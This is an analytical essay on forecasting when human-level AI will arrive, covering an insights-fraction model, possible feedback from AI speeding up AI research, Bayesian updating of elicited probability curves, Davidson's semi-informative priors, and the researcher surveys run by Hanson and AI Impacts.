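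They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a system to a given level. One estimate they use is that efficiency triples every year. This fits the insights model if each insight multiplies efficiency by the same factor. At 4 insights a year, each would have to raise efficiency by about 32% to triple it. A steady rate of insights then produces steady percentage growth in efficiency, and a rising percentage growth rate means a rising r. Real insights vary in size, so the fit is only approximate.

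The feedback works like this. More efficient algorithms produce more capable AI. More capable AI adds to the research effort, and the extra effort produces more efficient algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the strengths of the three steps, and progress accelerates by itself if the result is above 1:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which includes both people and computing power. They put it at 1 because efficiency and effort have both been tripling each year. The last term is how much AI capability rises with efficiency. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one scale, and estimate that it gains about 6.5 points each time efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. The middle term is the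 extra research effort that comes from one more point on the index. It has to be more than 1/6.5, so each point has to add more than about 15% to research effort.

Nobody has measured the middle term directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate using data from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but they think it is getting stronger.

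The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Labour is also only one part of research, so making engineers more productive raises the total effort by less. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, surveyed a wider group of technical workers and got answers between 1.4 and 2 times. Even a doubling over the same 16 points would be about 4% a point.

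But the 15% is also uncertain, because it assumes that efficiency triples each year, and another estimate they list, which covers all stages of training, is tenfold. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9%. A faster rise in research effort would raise the threshold again. Effort may well be rising faster than before, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. With inputs this uncertain, the calculation is only weak evidence against an acceleration.

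AI could also speed up research without self-sustaining acceleration, for example by permanently doubling its pace just once. In the invented example, this would halve all of A's waits, from 12.5, 50 and 200 years to about 6, 25 and 100. Her median would be the same as with 5% yearly growth, but her 90% quantile would be 100 years instead of 48.

### What the extra output consists of

Part of the evidence for a speed-up is about code. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code doesn't mean proportionally more research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company now finds people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

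This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing: speeding up one part of a process helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

times as fast. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time, an invented share, and AI makes it eight times as fast. Research as a whole then becomes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, research would only double in speed.

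Cunningham and colleagues also cite Anthropic's comparison of decisions about AI research, in which its Claude Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Judgement about research is more relevant to insights than lines of code are. But choosing well between possible next steps in a project is different from having an idea that changes the field, and Anthropic was assessing its own model.

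Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of network, where checking takes more. They also think it plausible that AI research agents will improve algorithms in ways that raise test scores but remain worse at major breakthroughs, such as systems that learn efficiently in new environments. That would be a serious problem for anyone who assumes that all insights arrive at the same pace.

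Suppose, with invented numbers, that 180 of the 200 missing insights are easy to check and 20 are not, and that researchers find 3.6 of the easy ones and 0.4 of the others each year. Each group would take 50 years to finish. If AI then makes the easily checked work ten times as fast, researchers find 36.4 insights a year in total, about nine times as many as before. At that pace, the model would forecast human-level AI in about five and a half years. But while the 180 easily checked insights would take only five years, the other 20 would still take 50, so the date of human-level AI wouldn't change.

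This case is extreme, because researchers freed from the easier work could move to the harder problems, and Cunningham and colleagues note that narrow advances might lead to broader ones. For example, an AI system trying to improve a test score might discover a method that lets models learn from far less data. They also point to limits on both kinds of research. New algorithms may need larger training runs before they bring gains, and researchers need computing power to test ideas. According to an estimate they cite, OpenAI used about a tenth of its 2024 research computing for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments.

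Forecasts on this question vary widely. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines better algorithms with more computing, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting contests) gave an 8% chance. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help.

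A forecaster can include this kind of doubt in the model by doing the calculation for each pace and weighting the results by how likely each pace is. Suppose A gives a 20% chance that the pace of insights triples now and an 80% chance that it stays at 4 a year. At the old pace, she gives a 28% chance of finishing within 25 years. At the tripled pace, 25 years would produce as many insights as 75 years at the old one, and her chance rises to 63%. The weighted average is 35%.

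## Whether an elicited curve is a prior, and how it should change

A will know more about AI next year than she does now, and her curve should change accordingly. The usual approach is to treat her present curve as a *prior*, a probability distribution that someone holds before considering a given piece of evidence. After considering the evidence, she has a *posterior*, which becomes her prior for the next piece of evidence.

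Some writers use "prior" only for what a person should believe if she knows nothing about the subject. Others use it for a starting point that deliberately leaves out part of what people know, so that they can add it later. A's curve is neither, because she has watched the field for years and her answers already reflect what today's systems can do and the fact that nobody has built human-level AI. When Epoch AI sorted published forecasts, it described explicit models as roughly "prior-forming" and people's judgements as roughly "posterior-forming". An elicited curve is a posterior by that division, even if someone later enters it into a model.

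Treating the curve as a prior commits A to updating it by Bayes' rule. She multiplies her probability for each value of X by how likely the new evidence would be if that value were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Treating it as a prior also commits her to having left that evidence out of the original curve.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The main objection to calling the curve a prior is that it already takes AI's record into account. Suppose that ten years ago a forecaster gave even odds that researchers had more than half of the needed insights. She thinks the results of the past decade were twice as likely if they did, so her odds are now two to one, or 67%. An analyst who treats this 67% as her prior and updates it on the same decade gets odds of four to one, or 80%, although neither of them has learned anything new. The same mistake can also make an estimate too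 low. If she gives little probability to X = 1 because human-level AI doesn't exist yet, an analyst shouldn't lower that probability again because seventy years of research have failed to produce it.

An elicited curve needs a date. A curve drawn in October 2026 can be a prior for evidence that arrives after that month, but nobody should update it on older evidence.

That works only if the later evidence is new to her. A paper published in December may report results she heard about in September, or reanalyse data she has known for years. An analyst also can't easily get a cleaner prior by asking what she would have believed without the last ten years of research, because she probably can't say. She may even have based her answer on a date. If she has read that human-level AI is about fifty years away and says "half" because that seems to fit, the Median Group's model will convert her answer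 back into roughly the date she read.

### What a curve assumes about the total

C's flat curve looks like the most modest of the four, since she treats every value of X as equally likely. But a belief about X is also a belief about N, the total number of insights needed. If researchers have found n of them, N = n/X, so N is greater than some number m exactly when X is less than n/m. For C that gives

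$$P(N > m) = P\!\left(X < \frac{n}{m}\right) = \frac{n}{m} \qquad (m \ge n)$$

With the invented figure of 200 insights found, she gives a 50% chance that the total is above 400, a 10% chance that it is above 2,000 and a 1% chance that it is above 20,000. This is a *Pareto distribution*, in which the probability of exceeding m falls as a power of m. More generally, a curve of the form F(x) = x^α, where α now stands for a positive number that sets the curve's shape, gives

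$$P(N > m) = \left(\frac{n}{m}\right)^{\alpha}$$

| Shape of the curve | Median fraction complete | Median total | Chance that the total is above 2,000 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | 25% | 800 | 32% | infinite |
| α = 1 (C) | 50% | 400 | 10% | infinite |
| α = 2 | 71% | 283 | 1% | 400 |

The expected total is αn/(α − 1) when α is above 1 and infinite otherwise. So C's distribution has an infinite mean, even though it gives a 50% chance to a total of 400 or less. She probably doesn't believe the expected total is infinite, which follows only from her having drawn a straight line.

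Oddly, her line also means that however many insights researchers have, she gives a 50% chance that doubling the number will be enough. If she had held the same flat belief when they had found only one, she would have given a 50% chance that the second would complete the set. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, makes the same objection to Pareto distributions over years of research, which give the same chance of success in the second year, after one failed year, as in the next thirty years after thirty failed ones. But anyone starting an ambitious project should expect it to take more than a year or two. He does think the pattern is reasonable much later, when a project has gone on far longer than anyone expected and the long failure is the main reason for doubt.

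There is another way to claim ignorance, which is to say that one doesn't know even the order of magnitude of N. A forecaster who thinks this might treat a total between 200 and 2,000 as exactly as likely as one between 2,000 and 20,000. Her belief is uniform in the logarithm of N. It needs an upper limit, M, because otherwise the probability would have infinitely many orders of magnitude to cover. Her curve for X is then

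$$F(x) = 1 + \frac{\ln x}{\ln(M/n)} \qquad \left(\frac{n}{M} \le x \le 1\right)$$

With M at 20,000, her median for X is 10%, and at 4 new insights a year her median wait is 450 years, compared with 50 for C. Both would say they have no idea how much is left. Raising M to two million lowers her median for X to 1% and lengthens her median wait to nearly 5,000 years, so her dates depend almost entirely on the limit M.

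Davidson recommends a log-uniform distribution only to someone who has a real reason for the limit. His example is someone who is sure that AGI will take at least 10^20 computer operations to develop and 90% sure that it will take no more than 10^40. A distribution with a Pareto-like tail would put more than half of her probability below 10^23, in the first three of the twenty orders of magnitude. A log-uniform distribution would spread her probability evenly across all twenty.

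### When insights arrive and human-level AI doesn't

Now let researchers find k more of the needed insights without reaching human-level AI. If building the system takes no extra time, the total must be greater than n + k. The forecaster deletes the part of her curve where X is n/(n + k) or more, because those values meant that the job would be finished by now. She scales up the remaining probability so that it adds to 1. Finally, she multiplies each remaining value of X by (n + k)/n, because researchers now have more insights than when she drew the curve. The new curve is

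$$F_{\text{new}}(x) = \frac{F\!\left(\dfrac{n}{n+k}\,x\right)}{F\!\left(\dfrac{n}{n+k}\right)}$$

For A, with n = 200 and k = 20, the cut-off is 200/220, or about 0.91. Her curve has a height of 0.955 there, so she deletes the 4.5% of her probability above the cut-off. The median of what remains is 0.483 on the old scale, and multiplying by 1.1 gives 0.53. The twenty new insights alone would have raised her median from 0.50 to 0.55, but updating on the absence of human-level AI cancels more than a third of that gain. At 4 insights a year, the twenty insights take five years, during which her median wait falls only from 50 years to about 48.5.

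The same news affects the other three forecasters very differently:

| Forecaster | Probability deleted | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| B (steep) | 0% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| C (flat) | 9% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D (two humps) | 20% | 0.50 | 0.19 |

B never thought the field was close to finishing, so she has nothing to delete. D had put 45% on the field being at least 80% done. Five uneventful years remove almost half of that, leaving most of her probability in the lower hump. Her median wait jumps from 50 years to about 230, although research has gone exactly as fast as she expected. (These figures join the points of her curve with straight lines, as with A's.)

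C's curve doesn't change, so neither does her median. With F(x) = x^α, the factor n/(n + k) appears to the power α in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, leaving x^α. C will say "half done" after 200, 400 or 4,000 insights. Her median estimate of the number remaining always equals the number already found, so if researchers find insights at a steady pace, her median wait gets longer every year.

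*Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson's summary of his work, shows what is wrong with the equivalent rule for time, that something should last about as long again as it already has. Someone applying the rule to a month-old building would guess that it will stand for another month. That guess ignores what everybody knows about buildings, just as C ignores everything about AI research except the number of insights.

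The time needed to build the system complicates the update. If building always took five years, the absence of human-level AI today would show only that researchers didn't have every insight five years ago. A forecaster might put 30% on X = 1 and think that, if X = 1, there is a 40% chance of a finished system within five years. If she also thinks success is impossible in that time when any insight is missing, five years without a system should lower her 30% to about 20%. The post *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* avoids this case because its author reads the model as assuming that AGI will require new theoretical breakthroughs, which rules out X = 1 before the user draws anything.

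### What else should move the curve

Over five years, researchers learn much more than that human-level AI has not yet arrived. For instance, they learn whether the missing problems are harder or easier than they looked. Suppose researchers have 200 insights, a forecaster thinks that 200 more are missing, and one of the missing ones turns out to be two. That alone hardly changes X. But if she concludes that most of the other missing insights will split in the same way, her estimate of the number missing rises to about 400 and X falls from 50% to 33%. If instead a single method solves several problems that she had counted separately, and she comes to expect only 100 more insights, X rises to 67%.

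A new test score should change her curve only if the score was more likely under some values of X than others. If she thought it equally likely whether the field was 20% or 80% complete, she has learned nothing about X from it, however impressive it is.

Davidson discusses several kinds of evidence about when AGI will arrive. One is the gap between today's systems and AGI. How far this should move a forecast depends on the size of the gap, the speed and steadiness of progress, and how confident the forecaster is about each. Experts' forecasts and estimates of the computing power required are also relevant. The evidence from economic history is mixed. Output per person in the United States has grown at a very steady rate for 150 years, which is some reason to doubt that a technology as disruptive as AGI is coming, but many models fitted to the much longer history of world output predict faster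 growth this century. Someone using the insights model should be careful with evidence about dates, because faster economic growth, for example, might come from a quicker pace of discovery and so be weak evidence of how many insights remain.

### Starting without the fraction

Davidson bases his own forecast on an imagined person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since received only annual updates on the number of researchers, the computing power they used and whether AGI existed yet. He asks what that person should predict in 2021, rather than what percentage of the way to AGI we are. By AGI he means one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. He calls the answer a "semi-informative prior", though he notes that it is technically also a posterior, because it takes account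 of the failure to build AGI by the end of 2020.

Davidson starts from Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only how many times it has risen before. He treats each year of AI research as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of producing AGI. After 64 failures, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by the end of 2036. Unfortunately, it also gives a 50% chance that researchers would have built AGI in their first year and a 91% chance that they would have built it within ten. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99%.

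His remedy is to choose the *first-trial probability*, the chance that the first trial succeeds, instead of accepting Laplace's 50%. If it is 1/b, then in his preferred version the chance of success in the next t trials, after f failures, works out as

$$\frac{t}{b + f + t - 1}$$

If the first-trial probability is 1/300 and there have been 64 failures, the chance of success in the next 16 years is 16/379, or 4.2%. A first-trial probability of 1/100 gives 8.9%, and 1/1000 gives 1.5%.

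C's flat curve gives a chance of k/(n + k) that the next k insights will complete the set. Laplace's rule, with each insight as a trial, gives almost the same chance, k/(n + k + 1). So C reasons as if she had thought human-level AI had about an even chance of arriving with the first insight, which is odd. If she instead gave the first insight a chance of 1/300, her median for X would be 29% after 200 insights and 36% after 400. Her median would keep rising towards a half, but never reach it, as long as the absence of human-level AI was her only evidence. Davidson doesn't use insights as trials, and the 1/300 is only an illustration.

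Another setting controls how fast repeated failure lowers the estimate. Davidson calls it the number of *virtual successes*, as if the forecaster had seen that many trials succeed before the real ones began. From a starting chance of 1/100 a year, fifty failures lower the estimate to 1/150 with one virtual success, 1/105 with ten, and 1/600 with a tenth of one. He finds the drop too small with ten and too large with a tenth, and mostly uses one.

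He chooses the first-trial probability by looking at how long comparable achievements have taken in four groups of cases. The table shows the chance of AGI by 2036 that each group suggests, before adjusting for how fast AI research is growing.

| Comparison | Chance by 2036 | Weight he gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | at least 1% | most |
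| Technologies that transformed work and society | at most 9% | some |
| Other ambitious technologies that scientists are working on now | at most 9% | little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 6% | least |

The first comparison rests on cases such as nuclear power and antibiotics, where researchers achieved very ambitious goals within a few decades. For the second, he counts only two transformations, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. The third limits his optimism, because giving every ambitious project the same good odds would predict many more breakthroughs than occur. He settles on a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure.

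He then changes what counts as a trial. Research fields typically grow by about 4% a year, but in his preferred source the number of AI papers grew by 11% a year. If each 4% of growth counts as one trial, AI research goes through between two and three trials a year, and his central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 8%. When he defines trials by growth in the computing power used for the largest system, the estimate rises to 15%.

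His final estimate combines all three kinds of trial and gives an initial 10% weight to the possibility that AGI can't be built. He then shifts weight away from the versions that gave AGI a higher probability of arriving by 2020. For example, if first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1000 start with equal weight, their weights after 64 years without AGI are 39% and 61%. He gets an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100 (range 5% to 35%).

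The failures since 1956 change a forecast less than one might expect. Someone who started with a 1/1000 chance of AGI per year would have lowered it only to 1/1064. Davidson concludes that past failure alone can't justify a chance below about 5% by 2036. A forecaster with a lower figure must have thought from the start that AGI would be extremely hard, or be relying on evidence that Davidson leaves out.

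### Objections to Davidson's method

Davidson leaves out what many people would consider the best evidence, which is how close today's systems are to AGI and how fast they are improving. He agrees that this may be the most important evidence available, and offers his figures as a starting point for people to adjust. They can also adjust the figures by ruling out AGI in the near future. If he assumes that nobody builds AGI by the end of 2025, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6%, partly because only eleven years are left instead of sixteen. That date has now passed, but a new calculation would also need the actual growth in researchers and computing power since 2020, which he could only forecast.

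Davidson's method is also less attractive when people can measure progress directly. For the number of transistors on a chip, for example, he says it makes more sense to extrapolate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to his report, describes the Median Group's model as a related attempt to use the fraction of progress, but warns that this fraction is hard to quantify for AGI. Davidson's later work moved away from the isolated observer. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), his Full Takeoff Model estimates how much computing power it would take to train AGI and includes the effect of AI on the speed of AI research.

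The choice of comparisons is another weak point. Davidson's reviewers suggested others, including immortality and turning lead into gold, and he calls all of his arguments from comparisons fairly weak. The starting date is also debatable, as it is for the Median Group's list of insights. People have wanted to automate their work since ancient times, so a critic could start counting failures in 5000 BC. Counting every year equally from then would cut the central calendar-year estimate from 4.2% to 0.2%. Davidson replies that ancient years should count for less than modern ones because technology progressed more slowly then. When he weights the years by technological progress, the period before 1956 amounts to only 139 trials and the estimate is 3.1%.

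A more technical complaint is that Davidson's simple model treats AI research as a series of independent attempts, each with the same chance of success. Researchers build on earlier work, and AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970. Davidson therefore tried models in which researchers must complete several separate tasks, or several steps in order, while keeping the chance of success in the first hundred years the same as in the simple model. After about fifty years, the chance of success in the next year was within a factor of two of the simple model's.

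These models give such similar answers because none of them includes an assumption about how many steps are left. All of them allow for the possibility that only one remained by 2020. When Davidson does specify the number, in an example that uses Laplace's first-trial probability of 50%, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% if one task remains, 4% if two remain and 0.8% if three do. The example exaggerates the effect because it treats the tasks as entirely unrelated, so solving 997 out of 1,000 would give no reason to think the last three were any easier. But even if the true effect is much smaller, a forecaster's knowledge of whether one task or three remain could change Davidson's estimate more than most of his own inputs do.

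## Surveys that asked AI researchers for the fraction

Hanson and AI Impacts have both asked AI researchers how much progress their own subfields have made, which is easier to judge than progress in AI as a whole.

### Hanson's survey, 2012 to 2017

Hanson asked what share of the distance to human-level abilities a subfield had covered in twenty years. He asked only people who had worked in their field for at least that long, so they could answer from memory. His own answer, for the probability-based areas he knew, was 5–10%, with no noticeable acceleration. He thought progress had arguably even slowed over thirty years, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book was such a big advance. A few other veterans at the 2012 conference roughly agreed with him.

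The demonstration that most impressed Hanson at that conference, a program that wrote sentences about short, simple videos, gives an idea of where the field stood. Human judges found 26.7% of the sentences true and thought 7.9% described something important in the video.

The table below lists most of the answers he collected afterwards. The last column adds the years remaining if progress continues at the same pace, so 5% in twenty years leaves 380 years to go.

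| Year | Researcher | Subfield | Covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Further wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | none | 380 years |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | none | 180 years |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | under 1% | not given | over 1,980 years |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | not given | 80 years |
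| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | past human level before the period began | not given | none |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | under 1% | faster | over 1,980 years |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early vision in humans | 5% | slower | 380 years |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | slower | 180 years |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | faster | 180 years |
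| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | faster | 380 years |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Human-understandable explanation | under 0.5% | not given | over 3,980 years |

AI Impacts extrapolated the answers in this way and got a median wait of 372 years from 2020. A 5% answer given in 2012 implies the same figure, because it means a wait of 380 years, eight of which had passed by 2020.

Hanson put the question to only about fifteen people, mostly at conferences, workshops and talks. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy in 2016, gave "people Robin Hanson happened to ask" as an example of a sample not chosen by any objective criterion. Meese studies human vision, so it isn't clear that his answer is about AI.

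People in nearly the same subfield also disagreed widely. Constraint satisfaction means finding a solution that meets many conditions at once, as in drawing up a timetable. Faltings and Kautz both told Hanson that programs had reached human level at this twenty years earlier, but Rossi, an expert in constraint reasoning, said that her field had come 10% of the way. They probably meant different things by human level. A program may draw up a timetable far faster than any person once somebody has written down the conditions, yet be very bad at finding out what the conditions are. On language, Cardie said 20% in 2013, but Kautz gave a lower figure, 10%, in 2016.

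In 2013 Hanson clarified that he wanted people to judge their area as researchers had conceived of it twenty years before, because otherwise they could define it in hindsight around whatever had gone well.

AI Impacts counted three people who saw no change in the pace of progress, four who saw acceleration and two who saw a slowdown. Six gave no answer, perhaps because Hanson hadn't asked them. All four reports of acceleration date from 2014 or later, and three of the four researchers said it had begun only in the previous few years. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was spreading through AI research at the time.

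Hanson concluded in 2012 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he later gave the same estimate, and he doubted that progress would be uneven enough for human-level AI to arrive without much warning.

### The same subfields in 2026

Cardie's answer implies human-level language processing in about 2093, and Kautz's implies 2196. By 2025, GPT-5 had scored full marks for reading and writing in Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-ability framework. Both dates now look far too late, although matching people on tests isn't the same as matching them at everything they do with language.

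Mitchell's estimate of 5% for analogical reasoning implies that the field will reach human level in 2392. The ARC-AGI puzzles are a rough test of this ability, because the solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule and apply it to a new case. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the testers' neutral software. That score would be surprising if the field had more than 350 years to go, though the puzzles cover only part of what Mitchell studies.

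Husfeldt's field is harder to judge. His answer implies that AI will reach human-level explanation in about the year 6000. Today's language models already explain their answers in fluent prose when asked, but those explanations may not give the true reasons for the answers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers in 2023 whether users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices. Only 20% thought this was more likely than not. The ten-ability framework offers no comparison for robotic grasping because it leaves out physical skills.

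Cardie may still have been right about the past. Natural language processing could have been 20% of the way to human level in 2013 and then covered most of the rest in a decade. Her answer gives a bad forecast only if one assumes that the rate of progress over the next eighty years would match that of the previous twenty.

### AI Impacts' 2016 survey

A much larger group answered a version of Hanson's question in 2016. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), each researcher named the area they had worked in longest, said how many years they had spent in it, and considered three levels of progress:

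- A: the level of the area when they began working in it
- B: its level now
- C: the level at which AI software would have roughly human-level abilities at the area's tasks

They then estimated what fraction of the distance from A to C the area had covered in getting to B. Hanson's period was always twenty years, but here it depended on the person. If someone has worked in an area for y years and answers f, the further wait at a steady pace is

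$$\frac{y}{f} - y$$

If someone with six years in the area answers 12%, that implies a total of 50 years, of which 44 remained in 2016. AI Impacts then subtracted four years so that all its figures count from 2020.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports on a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 took part. Each received only some of the questions, and AI Impacts had 111 responses to the one about how much of the distance the respondent's area had covered. AI Impacts left out the four people who answered 100% or more. The other 107 responses gave a median wait of 36 years, about a tenth of the figure from Hanson's survey.

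| Group | People | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents used | 107 | 36 years |
| Under 10 years in the subfield | 69 | 24 years |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 years |
| Named a broad field, such as machine learning | 69 | 32 years |
| Named a narrow subfield, such as robotics | 70 | 44 years |

The groups by experience correctly add up to 107. Of these people, 69 have under ten years of experience and 38, including the eight veterans, have at least ten. The groups by breadth add up to 139, which is impossible if each person belongs to only one. Perhaps someone copied the 69 from the experience groups by mistake, in which case only 37 people named a broad field. AI Impacts also gives the number of subfields as 42, but its "complete list" has 25 entries and includes image processing twice. The overall median may well be fine, but the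 gap between 32 and 44 years deserves little weight.

People who answered for the whole field implied an earlier date than people who answered for one subfield. This is odd because, as AI Impacts points out, if human-level machine learning includes human-level performance in every subfield, it can't arrive before the slowest subfield reaches that level. Many of the areas people named are methods or theories, such as optimisation and manifold learning, and it's hard to say what human-level ability would mean for them.

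### Why experience lengthens the wait

When AI Impacts compared the two surveys in 2020, Hanson pointed out that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. Applying the same restriction to the 2016 answers raises the median from 36 years to 142. AI Impacts suggests that most of the progress may have been recent, or that newer researchers may overestimate the significance of recent progress.

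A hypothetical subfield shows how recent progress could produce the effect. Suppose human level is 100 points, and the subfield stood at 10 points in 1996, 12 in 2011 and 20 in 2016. A researcher who joined in 1996 has seen it gain 10 points in twenty years, and at that pace the remaining 80 points would take 160 years. A researcher who joined in 2011 has seen it gain 8 points in five years, and at that pace the remaining points would take 50 years. Both researchers describe the subfield accurately, but the newcomer's forecast is better only if the recent pace lasts.

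When surveys asked for a date, newcomers did not expect human-level AI significantly sooner than more experienced researchers did. This is some evidence against the idea that newcomers are simply easier to impress, which should also lead them to give earlier dates. In 2016, Grace and colleagues found that researchers one standard deviation more senior gave dates about 10% later, a difference well within the margin of error. They measured seniority from the start of a PhD, which isn't quite the same as years in a subfield. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of time in the field on the dates people gave.

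Another explanation is that people may give much the same percentage whatever the period. If everyone in the 2016 survey had answered 12%, the formula would give a wait from 2020 of 25 years for someone with four years in a subfield, 84 years for someone with twelve, and 143 years for someone with twenty, which are very close to the medians of 24, 86 and 142 in the table. The differences between the waits would then come from the years spent in the subfield, and the percentages would contain hardly any information about progress.

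The raw percentages might not settle this, because acceleration can also produce similar answers from veterans and newcomers. In the invented subfield, where progress had sped up, the accurate answers are 11% for the veteran and 9% for the newcomer. A better check would be to ask the same veterans about two periods. If they say that their subfield covered 12% of the distance in twenty years and 10% in the last five, they are reporting acceleration. If they say 12% for both periods, they are probably not thinking much about the period.

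Chance could also have affected the result, because there were only eight veterans. Their median is the midpoint between the fourth- and fifth-longest waits, and one or two different respondents could have moved it by decades.

Experience doesn't account for the whole difference between the surveys either, since 142 years is still far below 372. In 2015, before AI Impacts ran its own survey, Grace suggested that Hanson's small sample might have included people from slow subfields or researchers who were hard to impress. The 2016 survey fits the first suggestion. AI Impacts notes that analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, both in Hanson's sample, don't appear in the 2016 answers, which came only from machine-learning researchers. Deep learning had made the most difference in machine learning, so these researchers had probably seen faster progress than most of the people Hanson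 asked.

### What the extrapolation assumes

The calculation assumes a steady pace, but Grace and colleagues report that 67% of respondents saw faster progress in the second half of their careers and only 10% in the first half. The median career was six years, so a typical respondent was comparing two three-year periods, which is a short time in which to detect a trend. If the acceleration continued, though, the calculated waits are too long. With a pace that grows 5% a year, Hanson's 380 years becomes 60 and his 180 becomes 46.

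A steady pace is also hard to reconcile with the growth in computing power. Suppose the computing power available to researchers grew a thousandfold during the twenty years in which a subfield covered 5% of the distance. Covering the other 95% in the same way would take nineteen more thousandfold increases, or a factor of 10^57, which no computer could supply. Anyone who thinks computing power contributed more than a little to the first 5% therefore has to reject the 380-year estimate, because progress will either slow when computing power stops growing so fast or need much less of it than the extrapolation implies.

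Percentages can also mislead when what they measure grows exponentially. A person whose savings double every year has only an eighth of her target three years before she reaches it. If researchers judge progress by something that grows similarly, "we have come 10% of the way" could be true even when most of the time needed has passed.

AI Impacts also assumed that human-level AI would arrive when the median subfield reached human level. In practice it took the median over respondents, so popular subfields counted more than small ones. If human-level AI needs every subfield, the median is too early, because the date depends on the slowest subfield, and four of the 107 answers implied waits of more than a thousand years. The median could also be too late, because, as AI Impacts notes, people might count a system as general AI when only a few subfields have reached human level. One general method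 could also bring many subfields to human level at about the same time, as language models have done for several tasks that used to have their own specialists. AI Impacts also raises the possibility that some subfields important to human-level AI don't exist yet, in which case the survey couldn't cover them.

Leaving out the four answers of 100% or more barely changes the 2016 result. If AI Impacts had counted them as waits of zero, the median would have moved two places down the ordered list of 107. The exclusion matters more for a sample as small as Hanson's, where Faltings and Kautz both named a subfield that was already finished. In principle, it also biases the estimate, because a finished subfield is evidence of how far the median subfield has to go.

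### The match with the direct forecast

The 2016 survey also asked directly for the year in which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing. AI Impacts defined this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 40 years away, or 36 years from 2020, which exactly matches the extrapolated figure. Someone might take this match as confirmation of both methods, especially after the large inconsistency that Grace had noticed in 2015.

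The match is much less impressive because the extrapolation disagrees with two of the survey's other results. AI Impacts asked other respondents for the chance of high-level machine intelligence within 40 years, and their median was 30%, not 50%. When it asked about the automation of all occupations, the median time until a 50% chance was 90 years.

The two questions also concern different endpoints. A subfield reaches human level when software is roughly as good as people at that subfield's tasks. High-level machine intelligence requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, including tasks in subfields that progress more slowly than the median. It should therefore come later, perhaps much later, so forecasts of the same date for both events are somewhat inconsistent.

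The extrapolated figure and the direct forecast are both 36 years, which looks like a coincidence. The agreement also depends on who was in the sample. Nearly two-thirds of the respondents had been in their subfield for under ten years, and their median extrapolated figure was 24 years, compared with 86 for the rest. With more veterans in the sample, the extrapolated figure would have risen, while the direct forecast would probably have stayed about the same, since seniority made so little difference to it.

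### Later surveys

The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeats the fraction question word for word. AI Impacts received 738 responses to the survey as a whole and published results for many of the other questions, but none for this one. It also released an anonymised dataset, from which someone could presumably calculate a new median. Grace and colleagues give no fractions for the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. They report only that most people said progress had sped up during their time in their area.

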